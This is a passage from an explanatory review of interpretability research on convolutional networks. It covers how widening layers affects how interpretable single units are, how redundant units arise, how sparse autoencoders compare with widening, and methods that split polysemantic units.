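Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, found that single units became harder to interpret as layers grew wider, while the layer as a whole revealed more. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, with either 20 or 2,048 units in the next-to-last layer, and both networks reached 99.0% accuracy. They then generated images for randomly chosen units. The images often resembled digits in the narrow network but not in the wide one.

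The researchers used an activation atlas to examine the whole layer. This method records the layer's activations for many pictures and arranges them on a map, with similar activations close together. It then divides the map into a grid, averages the activations in each cell and generates an image for each average, so the atlas shows directions across units instead of single units.

In the wide network's atlas, fours with a closed top formed their own group, as did twos with a loop and sevens with a crossing line. The narrow network's atlas showed none of these groups. The researchers found the same contrast on CIFAR-10 when they scaled all the layers, giving the next-to-last layer 64 units in the narrow network and 2,048 in the wide one. The wide network's atlas separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced, although the wide network was slightly less accurate than the narrow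 one (82% against 83%).

The extra information was useful for new tasks. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks to sort pictures into three broad classes, such as fish and flowers, then froze every layer except the last, which they retrained to distinguish the 15 narrower classes within those three. Wider networks were more accurate on the narrower classes, though width hardly affected accuracy on the broad ones.

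These results are evidence against the superposition prediction in a case that should have favoured it. A layer with 2,048 units has more than enough units for the features needed to recognise ten digits, but the network did not represent them in separate units. Gilboa and Gur-Ari conclude that the information was spread over the whole layer, with each unit carrying a smaller part of it.

One possible reason is that each unit in a very wide network has to change very little during training. If 20 units contribute equally to an answer, each supplies 5% of it, but with 2,048 units each supplies about 0.05%. In theory, the activations of extremely wide networks can stay close to their random starting values, which researchers call lazy training. But Gilboa and Gur-Ari point out that the final classifier uses only as many directions as there are classes, so a network could still learn clear features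 along those few directions. On CIFAR-10, they also set the training step size to 1 divided by the width, so the wide network took steps 32 times smaller. This difference in step size can't explain the result on digits, where both networks used the same one.

The evidence about single units is limited. The researchers judged the generated images by eye, without independent raters or a numerical score. People also predict a unit's responses better from photographs than from generated images. The networks had only four convolutional layers and processed small pictures. A 768-unit layer used to distinguish 365 kinds of scene may behave differently from a 2,048-unit layer used to distinguish ten digits.

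### New units that repeat old features

Extra units may also add little because they repeat what the layer already contains. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, kept a random subset of the units in a network's last hidden layer and switched off the rest, without retraining. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, about 100 of the 512 units were enough to keep training accuracy close to 100%. On CIFAR-100, about 200 of 1,024 were enough.

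Doimo and colleagues could reconstruct the activity of the whole layer almost perfectly from weighted sums of the activations in such a subset, and the remaining errors behaved like independent noise. They conclude that new units learn new features only up to a critical width. Beyond that width, new units repeat existing features, and the network becomes more accurate by averaging over the copies, just as repeating a measurement makes the average more precise.

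The copies are groups of units, so one subset of 100 can carry the same information as another without each unit having a duplicate. Copying should therefore limit variety, but it doesn't determine the share of interpretable units. The copies will be interpretable if the features already have their own units, but just as hard to interpret as the originals if the features are spread across the layer.

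Copying probably doesn't explain why AlexNet gained so few concepts beyond 768 units. Doimo and colleagues found copies only in networks that were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and that made no errors on their training pictures. AlexNet classified only about half of new scenes correctly, so it probably still made errors on its 1.6 million training pictures.

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) looked for surplus units in networks from a quarter to four times their normal width. Some units were prunable, meaning the network's answers stayed the same without them. Others were redundant, meaning a weighted sum of other units' activity could reproduce theirs. In 18-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet, prunability grew much faster than width, while redundancy grew about as fast as width. In AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10, the size of the random starting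 weights influenced which kind increased more with width.

A surplus unit can still be interpretable, such as a second snow detector in a layer that already has one. A wider layer can therefore keep the same share of interpretable units while fewer of them matter individually.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports more redundancy in larger and wider networks, such as a 101-layer ResNet. It suggests that an 18-layer ResNet may have too few units, which would make them more polysemantic. This fits the superposition prediction, but the two networks also differ in depth.

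### Widening a layer or adding an autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder also provides more units, but it leaves the trained network unchanged. Widening a layer before training changes what the network learns, so the extra units may represent new features, copy old ones or do very little. Widening also increases the computation the network needs, since tripling the units in two adjacent layers multiplies the number of weights between them by nine.

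Ordinary training also doesn't limit the number of active features the way an autoencoder does, so nothing forces a wide layer to give each feature its own unit. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* offers some evidence that this limit matters. In its experiments, adding a penalty on activity to a network's ordinary training made the units more specific, less polysemantic and less redundant, without any increase in width.

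Sparsity may therefore be part of why autoencoders raised the MIS of a ResNet layer. That result isn't directly comparable with the widened AlexNet's, because MIS measures predictability, while the AlexNet experiment counted concepts. A fair test would apply both measures to a widened layer and an autoencoder of the same size.

An intermediate option is to add units only where they are needed. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to find polysemantic channels in a trained network and split each one into several channels that each respond to only one of its concepts. This widens the layer after training, and single channels remain the units to interpret.

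### Splitting units without adding weights

No published experiment appears to have trained one image network at several widths, with everything else unchanged, and tested how predictable its units are to people. The closest recent work, *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), increased the number of units but kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, so the wider network couldn't do better simply by having more weights.

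The method splits each unit in a partly trained network. With an expansion factor of two, a unit with 32 inputs becomes two units with 16 inputs each and no inputs in common. The method duplicates the outgoing weights and removes the smallest weights to restore the original total. Training then continues for both the split network and the original.

In one test, the network had to decide whether any of eight groups of four inputs had all four inputs true, so each group acted as a feature whose inputs must be combined. The original network, with eight units, was 78.7% accurate. Splitting the units so that each group of inputs stayed together raised accuracy to 99.4%, while splitting them at random raised it to 88.7%. A random split can separate a group's four inputs, leaving no unit that receives them all.

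To measure how much features share units, Kong and colleagues calculated each feature's capacity from the list of weights w that connects it to the units:

capacity of feature i = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² ÷ sum over all features j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The dot stands for multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. When two units represent cats, cars and boats as directions 120 degrees apart, each feature's product with itself is 1 and its product with each of the others is −0.5. Each feature's capacity is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.67, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of units. With a unit for each feature, every capacity would be 1 and the total would be 3. In networks with 32 inputs and eight starting units, splitting that kept the groups together raised the total from 3.9 to 7.0, while random splitting raised it to 6.8.

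The benefit also appeared in image classification, mostly in small classifiers that took CLIP's description of each picture as input. One classifier instead worked directly on small pictures of clothing. After a random split, its accuracy rose from 63.5% to 79.8% with three units, but only from 85.2% to 86.1% with ten.

The gain shrank with width because the number of features to represent stayed roughly the same. When Kong and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-100 classes along with the width, splitting continued to help much more. The number of classes is only a rough substitute for the number of features, but the result supports the prediction's assumption that crowding depends on the number of features per unit. A wider layer that has to represent proportionally more features is therefore only a little less crowded.

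The experiment doesn't isolate width completely, because each new unit also has fewer inputs. Networks with the same number of units and weights generally did worse when the new units shared some inputs. Kong and colleagues therefore credit the separation of inputs, not the extra units alone. They measured accuracy and the overlap between weights, not whether people could understand the units. On images, grouping related inputs worked no better than splitting them at random, so the new units may interfere less with one another without matching anything a person would recognise.
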